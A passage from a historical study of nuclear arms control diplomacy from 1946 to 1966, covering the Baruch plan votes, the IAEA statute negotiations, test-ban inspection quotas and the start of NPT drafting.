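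He returned on 30 December, when the commission adopted the full report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening shows that the commission held this vote, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. Twelve delegations also took part, and the Council had only eleven members. Nobody had a veto in the commission, so the Soviet abstention did not block the report. It was a warning that the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, which it did only in June 1948.

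Peter Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had told the meeting that inspectors should work under their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". The Soviet Union was therefore no longer claiming, at least in words, a veto over each inspection. This was a real concession, because that part of the veto would have done the most damage.

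But Kihss was too hopeful about the rest. The Australian delegation to the United Nations recorded that Gromyko still wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first. The report put the ban in the same treaty as the controls and left the UNAEC to decide when each stage of the transition was complete. The UNAEC had just sided with the United States by ten votes to none, and the Soviet Union would have had to rely on it to judge whether the Americans were stalling.

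Gromyko offered to go through Baruch's proposals item by item. The Australian delegate replied that this would throw away six months of work. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses but did not press the idea. A separate vote might have shown how much of the inspection system the Soviet Union would support, but given Baruch a less impressive result. Baruch and his staff resigned soon afterwards, leaving Warren Austin, the American representative at the United Nations, to argue the case in the Security Council.

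### Deadlock, 1947 to 1949

The Department of Energy's *International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. In March the Security Council sent the subject back to the UNAEC and asked for a second report. Some of the plan's American designers wanted to withdraw from the talks, but Wu writes that consultations with allies discouraged this.

The Soviet delegation proposed twelve amendments to the first report. They raised questions that had divided the two sides from the start, including whether the ban and the controls should be in one treaty or several, and, if several, which should come first. On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented fuller proposals. One convention would outlaw atomic weapons, and another would create an international control commission with limited rights of inspection, subject to the Security Council veto. This offer was more definite than his offer a year earlier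 because it included an inspectorate. But it relied on inspecting national plants, an approach the American consultants had rejected in 1946, and the veto clause cast doubt on the concession Gromyko had made in December.

The majority kept its own plan, under which an international agency would manage the dangerous plants itself. In September the UNAEC approved a second report elaborating this plan, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan, did not take up the report.

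In May 1948 delegates to the UN Atomic Energy Commission admitted in the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) that they had reached an impasse and could not draft a treaty. They asked to suspend their work. The votes of these years show that the two camps' positions changed little.

| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
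| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC | Adopt the first report | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 September 1947 | UNAEC | Adopt the second report | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 May 1948 | UNAEC | Suspend its work | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the majority plan | 9 | 2 (Soviet veto) | 0 |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the reports to the General Assembly | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority plan | 40 | 6 | 4 |

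Before the Soviet veto in June 1948, Dmitry Manuilsky of Ukraine made the case for banning atomic weapons before setting up controls. In a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), he accused the Americans of trying to control things instead of people's actions. He argued that nobody discussing a ban on chemical warfare had insisted on first controlling the raw materials of every country's chemical industry. He imagined Chicago banning the slaughter of cattle, and its butchers replying that the city must first control the ore used to make their knives.

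Manuilsky was right that the Geneva Protocol had banned the use of gas without controlling its production. But the protocol had also let states keep their stocks, and the Americans' greatest fear was a hidden stock of bombs. A government could also build bombs in secret, whereas a city can see whether its butchers are still killing cattle. He had a better case when he complained that the commission's experts could not visit any American plant working on atomic weapons.

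The General Assembly approved the majority plan that November in a non-binding resolution. It also asked the UNAEC's six original sponsors to find out whether any basis for agreement existed. Soviet officials were then drafting instructions on a proposal for quotas on atomic production. They considered quotas useless unless governments first prohibited atomic weapons, the same order they had wanted since 1946.

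On 15 June 1949 the UNAEC's working committee resolved, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, that further study would not be useful until the six had met and reported a basis for agreement. After three years of debate, the United Nations was asking the main powers to meet by themselves, as Stimson had wanted them to do at the start.

By then it was very late for a private bargain. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, and Truman announced it on 23 September. A month later, the six reported that they still had fundamental differences. The majority thought world security should come before national sovereignty and accused the Soviet Union of putting its sovereignty first. In November the General Assembly suspended the UNAEC's work.

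### What the majority gained and cost

The friendly majority gave the American plan legitimacy it would have lacked as a private offer. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for it, as did Washington's closest partners. Public debate also put some pressure on Moscow. Molotov proposed adding inspection to the Soviet position because the Americans were criticising its absence, and he might not have done so in private negotiations. When American officials lost patience in 1947, their allies helped keep them in the talks.

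But the majority also made it easy for the Americans to carry on without deciding what they would concede to the Soviet Union, the one government whose consent they lacked. In June 1948 the secretary of state, George Marshall, sent Austin instructions, which the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*. Austin was to show the world that the majority plan was sound and that the Soviet Union refused to accept it. The debate had to finish before July, when Ukraine would take the chair of the Security Council. Marshall also planned discussions with as many governments as possible, except the Soviet Union and its satellites. "In the unlikely event" that the Soviets voted yes, Austin was to have the debate adjourned and wait for further instructions.

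After two years of deadlock this was a reasonable forecast, and the telegram does not prove that the Americans had negotiated in bad faith in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe go further, judging that the administration had lost any hope it had in international control by mid-1946 and continued the talks only for propaganda. That seems too strong if applied to everyone involved, since some of the plan's designers were disillusioned enough in 1947 to suggest leaving the talks. By 1948, though, both sides were mainly addressing other governments and the public.

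The votes also made agreement harder. Each time the commission voted ten to none or ten to one, Soviet leaders could see how a vote to punish them would probably go if they gave up the veto. The votes committed the majority to the details, so by 1947 an American concession would have meant reopening a text that nine other governments had approved.

### Britain during the talks

While Britain was voting with the United States in New York, the two governments were quarrelling in private about atomic cooperation. Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King had signed a short memorandum in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation" among their countries. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic adviser, describes how officials then tried to replace the wartime Quebec Agreement. The American negotiators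 pointed out that Article 102 of the UN Charter might require them to register a new agreement with the United Nations, and they worried that publicity would harm the talks on international control.

In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body that oversaw wartime cooperation. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that they would have to report this arrangement as well, and that nothing should compromise the United Nations talks. This argument had some merit, because Moscow would have had little reason to trust an international authority if the United States had been secretly helping an ally build plutonium plants while proposing to hand such plants over to the authority.

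But the Americans had other motives. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium for research and possibly for industrial or military use. American officials did not want to help build them in a country that would be so exposed in a future war. Attlee pressed Truman, who answered that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science. Attlee complained that Britain had given up its own projects during the war, and that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, where they benefited, but much less on anything that would benefit Britain.

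The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made the cooperation Britain wanted illegal. In January 1947 Attlee and a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. The American refusal contributed to this decision by leaving Britain unable to rely on a partnership, but it was not the only cause, since Britain had already chosen to produce plutonium. Britain tested its first bomb, built without American help, in October 1952.

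American officials became more flexible when they needed uranium. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States divided new ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it could use and the Americans with too little. Washington reopened negotiations in November 1947. Arneson records that the two sides set down their agreement of January 1948 in a minute of the Combined Policy Committee, the method the Americans had rejected in April 1946. The UNAEC was still meeting, so concern for the United Nations talks can explain only part of the earlier refusal.

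The new arrangement gave the United States most of the available ore and Britain an exchange of information in nine areas. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to consent before the United States used the bomb. According to *The Atomic Marshall Plan*, Britain did not restore the nuclear relationship it wanted until 1954.

### Whether Stimson's approach would have worked

One argument that Stimson's proposed direct offer to Moscow was a missed chance is that nobody ever put its terms to Stalin. The offer included an immediate mutual halt to bomb work, whereas Baruch's plan delayed the American halt until the controls worked. Stalin's refusal of Baruch's plan therefore does not show how he would have answered Stimson's offer.

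The timing would also have been better in September 1945, when Washington had not yet published a plan, Congress had not restricted the sharing of information, and no majority had voted for a text. By the time the six sponsors consulted in 1949, the United States had more than a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union was about to test one.

Stalin's emergency bomb programme was already three weeks old when Stimson sent his memorandum to Truman. This is serious but not decisive evidence against a missed chance for agreement. A government with no bomb might start a crash programme either to build one or to gain something to bargain with, and nobody offered Stalin a mutual halt that would have shown which he intended.

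Gromyko later gave more direct testimony, saying he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." The second remark leaves a slight possibility that a chance was missed, because an early American halt might have changed what Stalin believed about Truman. But Gromyko was speaking some forty years after the talks, and his recollection appears in a biography published in 2009. He had also spent his career defending Soviet policy, and might have preferred to remember Stalin's choice as a response to Truman's.

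Stimson's own terms may be the greatest difficulty. A halt in the autumn of 1945 would have left the Americans with their factories, their trained staff and the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and the Soviets with none of these. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States could have resumed production quickly while the Soviet Union was still years from a weapon. Stalin could reach equality by refusing the offer and continuing his programme, and he did so in four years. A say in when the impounded bombs could be used might have tempted him, but it would have depended on the Americans keeping their word.

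Stimson's memorandum left out inspection, which would have been the next obstacle because neither Congress nor the military was likely to accept a halt that nobody could check. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Historians they cite say Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil and had little fear of an arms race.

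Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. They think much larger changes might have mattered, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, military parity between the two powers, or leaders on both sides who feared an arms race far more. Stimson's order of negotiations was designed mainly to reduce suspicion, but it would have had to overcome several obstacles at once.

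A private American approach to Moscow might have reduced suspicion somewhat, because the Soviet government would have heard the offer before Washington, London and Ottawa published a joint declaration. It would also have given both governments less reason to take positions for public effect. But it would have removed the public criticism that pushed Molotov towards inspection. Direct talks could also offend allies, as Byrnes's trip to Moscow in December 1945 offended Britain and especially France.

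The order in which the United States approached its negotiating partners could have made the most difference to timing. According to a cable that Holloway discusses, Ambassador Smith told a Soviet official in November 1946 that Truman was interested in atomic control, and asked to see Stalin. By then Baruch's plan had been public for five months and he was about to force a vote on it, so there was much less room to change the terms through a private conversation than there would have been a year earlier.

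A direct American offer to Stalin would probably have failed as well, because no choice of negotiating partners would have given the United States and the Soviet Union equal arsenals, opened Soviet territory to inspectors or ended the two countries' rivalry in Eastern Europe. But if Stalin had refused a mutual halt in 1945, the Americans would have learned more about his intentions than they did from his rejection of a plan that let them keep their bombs until its final stage.

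## The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953 to 1957

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested atomic bombs. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), after years of secret production it seemed inspectors could no longer be sure that neither the Americans nor the Soviets had hidden some bomb material. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute and later worked there for more than two decades. Eisenhower looked for a smaller step that the two rivals could take without first settling how to inspect each other.

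### What Eisenhower proposed

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the governments most involved in atomic energy, including the Soviet Union, contribute some of their natural uranium and fissionable material (enriched uranium or plutonium) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially generating electricity in countries short of power.

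The plans of 1946 had asked governments to hand their mines and plants to the Atomic Development Authority or to destroy their bombs. Eisenhower asked only for donations of nuclear material, which a government could make while still building weapons and admitting no inspectors. He expected the first donations to be small, and thought the plan's great virtue was that it avoided the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) credits his speech with countering a successful Soviet propaganda campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons, so Moscow had some reason to distrust it.

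Eisenhower hoped that the donations would begin to shrink the world's atomic stockpiles. The stockpiles would shrink only if donors gave away more material than they produced. A country that produced 1,000 kilograms of bomb material a year and gave the agency 50 would still add 950 to its stockpile.

### The private exchange with Moscow

The United States approached the Soviet Union first. On 11 January 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles handed the Soviet ambassador a note proposing private talks, limited at first to their two governments. In 1945, Dulles had wanted to take atomic energy straight to the General Assembly. The Soviet government agreed to the talks on condition that every second meeting deal with a pledge not to use nuclear weapons. In Berlin on 30 January, Molotov suggested that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the People's Republic of China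 make this pledge and join the later atomic talks. Dulles refused to treat Communist China as a power with special responsibility for world peace.

On 19 March Dulles sent Moscow an outline of the agency. Molotov replied on 27 April but mostly ignored the outline. He argued that small donations would not reduce the stockpiles, and that reactors generating electricity would also produce material for weapons. He therefore wanted governments to renounce the use of nuclear weapons before they discussed peaceful uses. In 1946 the Soviet government had also wanted a promise about weapons to come first.

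Molotov was right about the reactors. Gerard Smith, an American official whom Fischer quotes, recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov knew more about the technology than Dulles did. When the Soviets later asked how the United States would stop the spread of bomb material, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found".

In notes of 1 May and 9 July, the Americans replied that a paper promise might tempt an aggressor to attack, and that they had never meant the agency to control atomic weapons. The second point was hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's hope of reducing the stockpiles, but it removed the agency from the dispute over which obligation came first. The Americans also told Moscow that the United States was free to go ahead with other countries.

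### The eight suppliers

That summer the Americans turned to their closest atomic partners, Britain and Canada. The three agreed to add France, along with Belgium and South Africa, the two chief uranium producers. Australia and Portugal joined later, so that the group included every substantial uranium producer outside the Soviet bloc.

American officials knew that this membership would cause trouble at the United Nations, since it included no Asian or Latin American state. They considered inviting India and Brazil, and recognised that other governments would then support the group's decisions more readily. But they thought eight governments were already rather a lot to draft a text, and they wanted the agency to start work soon.

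The United States, Britain and Canada wrote the draft and showed it to the other five governments in March 1955. The hardest question was who would sit on the Board of Governors, which would run the agency. All eight governments wanted permanent seats. They settled on a board of sixteen, with five seats for the main contributors of fissionable material and technical help, five for uranium and thorium producers, and six for states elected by the whole membership.

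Moscow's absence also affected the plan for supplying material. In November 1954 the American delegate at the United Nations said that the agency might do better as a "clearing-house", arranging transfers between countries, than as a store of fissionable material. Without matching Soviet donations, a store would only have moved American material into the agency's custody. The draft allowed for both arrangements.

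At first the eight intended to finish the statute themselves and let other countries sign it. It would take effect once eight states, including three of the five leading atomic powers, had ratified it. They sent the draft to 84 governments on 22 August 1955, but at the General Assembly that autumn many delegates complained of having too little say. The eight then promised a conference of all prospective members, where other governments could still change the text.

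### Why Moscow joined

Soviet policy had begun to change in the autumn of 1954. On 22 September Moscow offered to examine American ideas for keeping civilian material out of weapons, and on 29 November it agreed that talks on peaceful uses need not wait for a pledge on weapons. In April 1955 the Americans told Moscow they were negotiating a statute with seven other governments. On 18 July the Soviet government said it would take part and give the agency 50 kilograms of fissionable material.

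Fear of exclusion fits these dates best. Holloway finds in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Soviet leaders expected the agency to offer political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy worldwide. If they had stayed out, the Americans and their partners would have written the rules without them. Moscow risked losing influence over those rules more than it risked losing the market, since it was already helping several countries with their atomic programmes by July 1955 and could still have competed for customers.

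The agency's modest aims limited what governments risked by joining, but they cannot explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind, because the proposal had been just as modest when Molotov dismissed it in April 1954. Inspectors would visit only projects that the agency helped or that governments asked it to inspect. The Soviet Union expected to be a supplier, so membership would not open any of its plants to inspection. Neither rival therefore faced the transparency-security trade-off that had made the plans of 1946 so threatening to Moscow.

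The change of leadership has a similar weakness as an explanation. Stalin died in March 1953, and Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. That is plausible, but his successors resisted the plan for most of 1954, and Molotov was foreign minister throughout. Nikolai Bulganin became premier in February 1955, after Moscow had already dropped its main condition.

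The Soviet Union was probably able to join because it had new leaders and would give up little by joining. The American decision to go ahead probably hastened Soviet entry, though the evidence for this is mostly timing. During the United Nations disarmament debate in the autumn of 1954, the Soviet Union also softened its demand that a weapons ban come before any control system, so its new position on the agency may have been part of a wider shift.

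### From eight to twelve

On 1 October 1955 the Soviet government sent its comments on the draft and proposed a meeting of experts from the eight countries, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. To keep the Soviets from taking the initiative, the State Department issued its own invitations that month and added India and Brazil. The twelve countries negotiated in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956.

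The twelve negotiating countries enlarged the board from sixteen seats to twenty-three, using a formula that India devised. The five countries most advanced in atomic energy would hold seats for as long as they kept their lead. The formula also divided the world into eight regions and gave a seat to the most advanced country in each region that had none of those five. Two more seats would go to other uranium producers and one to a supplier of technical help. The full membership would elect the remaining ten. The arrangement served the negotiators' own interests, since nine of the twelve could expect a continuous seat and the other three a seat every second year. Countries no longer had to contribute anything to qualify for a reserved seat.

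Safeguards became stricter as the group grew, the reverse of what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument for starting small would lead one to expect. Before the talks, American officials had decided that the inspection clauses of 1955 were too vague for the United States to supply the agency. They proposed detailed rules modelled on American agreements with individual countries. The agency would examine reactor designs, require records and control the plutonium that reactors produced. Its inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material. The Americans could press for these rules because they would be supplying much of the fuel, and the leading atomic powers could easily accept them since they did not expect to receive any fuel themselves.

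Moscow won some changes too. The agency would report on questions of international peace and security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, note in *Atoms for Peace* that the negotiators also dropped a clause the Soviet Union opposed, which would have given the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over disputes. The Soviet Union failed to open membership to every state, which would have let in the People's Republic of China.

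### The conference of 1956

Eighty-two states attended the conference that opened at United Nations headquarters on 20 September 1956. The twelve had drafted its rules, which required a two-thirds majority for any amendment, and they defended their text together. The Soviet delegate urged everyone to accept the board formula unchanged, and his American counterpart agreed that altering even a small part would upset the whole compromise. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment to give Africa and the Middle East more seats, but it failed on a vote of 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions.

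Röhrlich writes in *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that uranium producers and the future recipients of aid often faced each other as rival blocs, while American-Soviet understanding was at times strikingly good. The division between Washington and Moscow was no longer the main one. Many developing countries warned against "atomic colonialism".

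These countries could not change the board, but they gained more power for the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members. They also won a promise that members would consider reviewing the statute after five years. The main terms changed as follows.

| Subject | Eight-nation draft, August 1955 | Twelve-nation draft, April 1956 | Final statute, October 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Governors | 16 seats, 6 of them elected | 23 seats, 10 of them elected | No change |
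| Powers of all members | Elect part of the board and approve the budget | Also propose business to the board and ask it for reports | Also approve the director general and decide matters the board refers to them |
| Safeguards | Inspection in general terms | Detailed inspection, and agency control of all plutonium from its projects | Countries may keep the plutonium they can use, and any state may volunteer for inspection |
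| Supply of material | Agency may store material or arrange transfers | Agency must accept all fissionable material offered | No change |
| Founding members | Members of the UN or its specialised agencies | No change | No change |

The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* calls the agency the first major international organisation whose formation developing countries influenced considerably. Much of that influence came before the conference opened. Complaints in the General Assembly had secured the conference, and India, as one of the twelve, had designed the board formula.

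The conference adopted the statute unanimously on 23 October, with 81 states in favour according to Goldschmidt's *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977). Seventy states signed it three days later. In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), Bechhoefer considered the negotiations' success their most significant feature. He and Stein recommended the same procedure for future treaties, with a small but representative group writing the text and a conference of all members able to change it only by a two-thirds vote.

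That recommendation fits the later rounds better than the first, because the original eight countries were not representative and had to give up their plan to finish the statute alone. The low stakes also helped, since the negotiators could add seven board seats without exposing any country's arsenal.

### India's objection to safeguards

Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates, and India led the opposition. It wanted each agreement between the agency and a country to settle which safeguards applied, so that some countries could accept fewer than the statute described. It also wanted inspectors to account only for the fissionable material the agency supplied, and not for natural uranium or the plutonium that reactors made from it. Countries would be able to stockpile this plutonium, under safeguards, for future peaceful use. The Indian delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha,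 argued that without these changes the agency could interfere in countries' economic life forever, and that the board might withhold fuel for political or commercial reasons unrelated to security.

India also pointed out that inspection could not stop agency fuel from indirectly helping a country make weapons. Inspectors could confirm that the fuel stayed in a civilian reactor, but receiving it could free the country's own uranium for bombs. India therefore suggested denying help to any state with a military programme. The Soviet delegate supported the complaint about unequal treatment, saying that safeguards would be meaningful only if they also applied to suppliers and formed part of a general ban on nuclear weapons.

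The Americans replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time, so India's proposal would leave large stocks of bomb material in many parts of the world. This was a strong answer on plutonium, because a government could expel the inspectors and keep the stock. They also had good reason to keep natural uranium in the accounts, since a country could use it to make plutonium in a reactor. India had an interest here because it planned to run its own reactor on natural uranium. But the Americans had no real answer on equality, because the statute did put the burden of inspection on countries that needed help.

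The delegates compromised on plutonium. Suppose a country's reactor produced 10 kilograms a year and its laboratories could use 2. The April draft gave the agency control of all 10, while India would have let the country keep all 10 under inspection. Under the final text, the country could keep 2 and had to deposit the other 8 with the agency, but could ask for them back once it had a use for them. Countries still had to account for natural uranium. The compromise removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote.

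### What the agency could not do in 1957

The statute came into force on 29 July 1957, and the first General Conference met in Vienna that October. Members had to pay their share of the budget and pass on information they judged helpful, but they accepted safeguards, which included inspection, only if they took the agency's help or volunteered. Thailand had proposed the clause that let any state volunteer. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported it but did not offer to put their own programmes under inspection, so the agency had no power over their weapons or the plants that made them.

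The agency also could not enforce its rules on a government determined to break them. The board could stop its help and demand its material back, but as Bechhoefer and Stein admit, recovering it would depend on the offender's cooperation. Security Council sanctions could still be vetoed, which Baruch had refused to accept in 1946.

Countries also did not have to use the agency. By the time the statute was complete, the United States had negotiated 41 atomic agreements with 39 countries. The recent American agreements contained safeguards much like the agency's, but the Soviet Union asked its customers only to promise peaceful use and return their spent fuel. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the agency and offered to match other members' contributions until July 1960, but many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly so that they could choose who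 received American material.

The agency also had no working inspection system in 1957. It could not design one in detail until it knew what kinds of reactor it would inspect, and it could not supply those reactors until the system was ready. Fischer writes that by 1958 the political climate had changed so much that the agency could not begin some of its main tasks. It never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, and it began inspecting all of a country's nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

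## The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the supplier guidelines, 1958 to 1978

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused alarm well beyond Japan. On 31 October 1958 the three governments opened talks in Geneva on banning all tests. France and China, which were both developing nuclear weapons, did not take part. Over the next twenty years, small groups that included the United States and the Soviet Union also settled the main terms of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and a set of rules for nuclear exports.

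### Counting inspections

The Geneva talks depended on whether anyone could detect a secret test. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders, but one deep underground mostly shakes the earth, much as a small earthquake does. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs concluded that 170 control posts could detect tests in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

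Moscow wanted the host country to supply most of the staff, and it wanted what amounted to a veto over visits. In May 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested replacing the veto with a fixed number of visits that inspectors could make without a vote. After that the two sides argued mainly about the number.

The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors. If inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have a one in five chance of a visit, and a series of five tests would have about a two in three chance of at least one visit. With three inspections a year, the usual Soviet figure, the chance for a series of five would be about one in seven. Intelligence reports could improve these odds by pointing inspectors to the likeliest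 sites. Better seismology could also reduce the number of visits needed by leaving fewer tremors unexplained. If there were only 40, eight visits would cover one in five.

The offers below come from Burr and Montford's documents and Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | American and British figure (visits a year) | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
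| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | None, if the ban leaves out underground tests | None |

A technical mistake had made the early talks harder. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data showed many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion, and it was right to doubt the figures, because an American air force office had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The office's work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

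By early 1963 the two sides differed by only two or three inspection visits. Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number would have been enough, since other problems remained. Khrushchev's objection to inspectors also went beyond testing. He wrote of the inspectors in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted inspections to bring spies into the country. He had some reason to think so, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society. The 1946 talks had faced the same trade-off between transparency and security, and negotiating in a group of three did not ease it.

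### Moscow, July 1963

On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British presented two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests, while the other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Each side could detect tests in those three environments without entering the other's territory, so the second draft needed no inspectors and was, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, a closed deal. It also restricted testing less than a full ban. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had pointed out that summer that the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

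Moscow rejected both drafts. But the Cuban missile crisis that October made both governments more interested in a test ban, and Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June 1963 pleased Khrushchev. On 2 July Khrushchev said a limited ban was feasible because it would avoid the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association.

Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July 1963. According to the U.S. State Department, he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, and the visitors replied that they would accept a ban in three environments without any. Khrushchev had also been seeking a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. The Americans answered that this would need their allies' agreement and was not necessarily linked to a test ban. The negotiators finished quickly partly because they kept to a subject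 that the three governments could settle by themselves. They initialled the treaty on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

The *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (UK Foreign Office, 1964) is open to all states but gives the three "Original Parties" special powers. It took effect on 10 October, once those three had ratified it, and any amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all three Original Parties. Other governments could therefore join on the Original Parties' terms or stay out, and 108 eventually signed. Any party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

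Iraq's delegate told the United Nations that constant pressure from the non-aligned states on the nuclear powers had prepared the way for the test ban treaty. According to a United Nations record, he regretted that the treaty allowed underground tests. Those tests became routine, and the arms race between the two largest nuclear powers continued.

### France and China

The Soviet draft had listed France as an original signatory. Khrushchev agreed to remove France after Harriman accepted that it should join once the treaty was complete. That left President Charles de Gaulle with a finished text. According to another U.S. State Department note, Kennedy had instructed his ambassador in Paris before the talks to promise close discussion among the three Western nuclear powers if a ban came near, to take account of French needs. But Kennedy offered this discussion on 25 July, the day the negotiators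 initialled the treaty, in *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*. He asked de Gaulle to reserve judgment and said the United States would explore alternatives to French tests in the three environments.

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much to offer France. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, wanted the United States to approach de Gaulle before his press conference on 29 July, in case he took a position he could not abandon. McCone's account in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) describes the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, as unresponsive. Ball objected in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* that giving France nuclear help would contradict the policy of discouraging independent national arsenals. De Gaulle rejected the treaty on 29 July.

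An earlier approach to France might have caused less offence, but France was still developing its weapons and would still have needed tests more than the three signatories did. The United States could have made up for the lost tests only by helping France build the kind of independent force it opposed.

China's exclusion was partly deliberate. American officials hoped that a treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop its bomb programme, or at least isolate it. Harriman believed that Khrushchev, who was quarrelling bitterly with the Chinese leadership, also wanted to isolate them. On 31 July China proposed that the heads of all governments meet to discuss destroying every nuclear weapon. A week later its ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, asked his American counterpart how a few nuclear powers could decide by themselves issues that affected all of humanity. The Office of the Historian's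 *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) also records his complaint that the treaty let the Americans keep making bombs while restricting countries that had none.

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France held 50 in the South Pacific. The treaty did not stop either country, although some American analysts had expected it to help. A larger conference probably would not have led China to give up its programme either, unless the existing nuclear powers had agreed to disarm.

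### The Irish resolution and the committee of eighteen

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began in a broad forum, the United Nations. Ireland had been raising the spread of nuclear weapons there since 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an international agreement. States with nuclear weapons would agree not to hand over control of them or help others make them, and states without them would agree not to make them or acquire control of them. The resolution did not include a draft treaty or specify who would check compliance.

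The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which opened in Geneva in March 1962, took on the drafting. It had five Western members, five Soviet-bloc members and eight non-aligned or neutral members: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France never took its seat. The committee worked by consensus, with the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent co-chairmen. In practice, the two delegations agreed on recommendations and then put them to the other members.

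In November 1965 the General Assembly asked for a treaty without loopholes and with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had each submitted a draft, and neither could accept the other's.

### A NATO force or a treaty

The main obstacle was an American plan for a multilateral nuclear force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that several NATO allies would own and operate together. The Kennedy administration saw it as a way to satisfy West Germany without a German bomb, but the Soviet Union thought it would put nuclear weapons within German reach. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed the force, and a ban on transferring weapons to groups of states would rule it out.

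In 1966 the Americans had to choose between the plan and the treaty. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) describes the bargaining in detail. Timerbaev was one of the Soviet negotiators and gives his own side generous credit, but he draws on American records and the recollections of his American counterpart, George Bunn.

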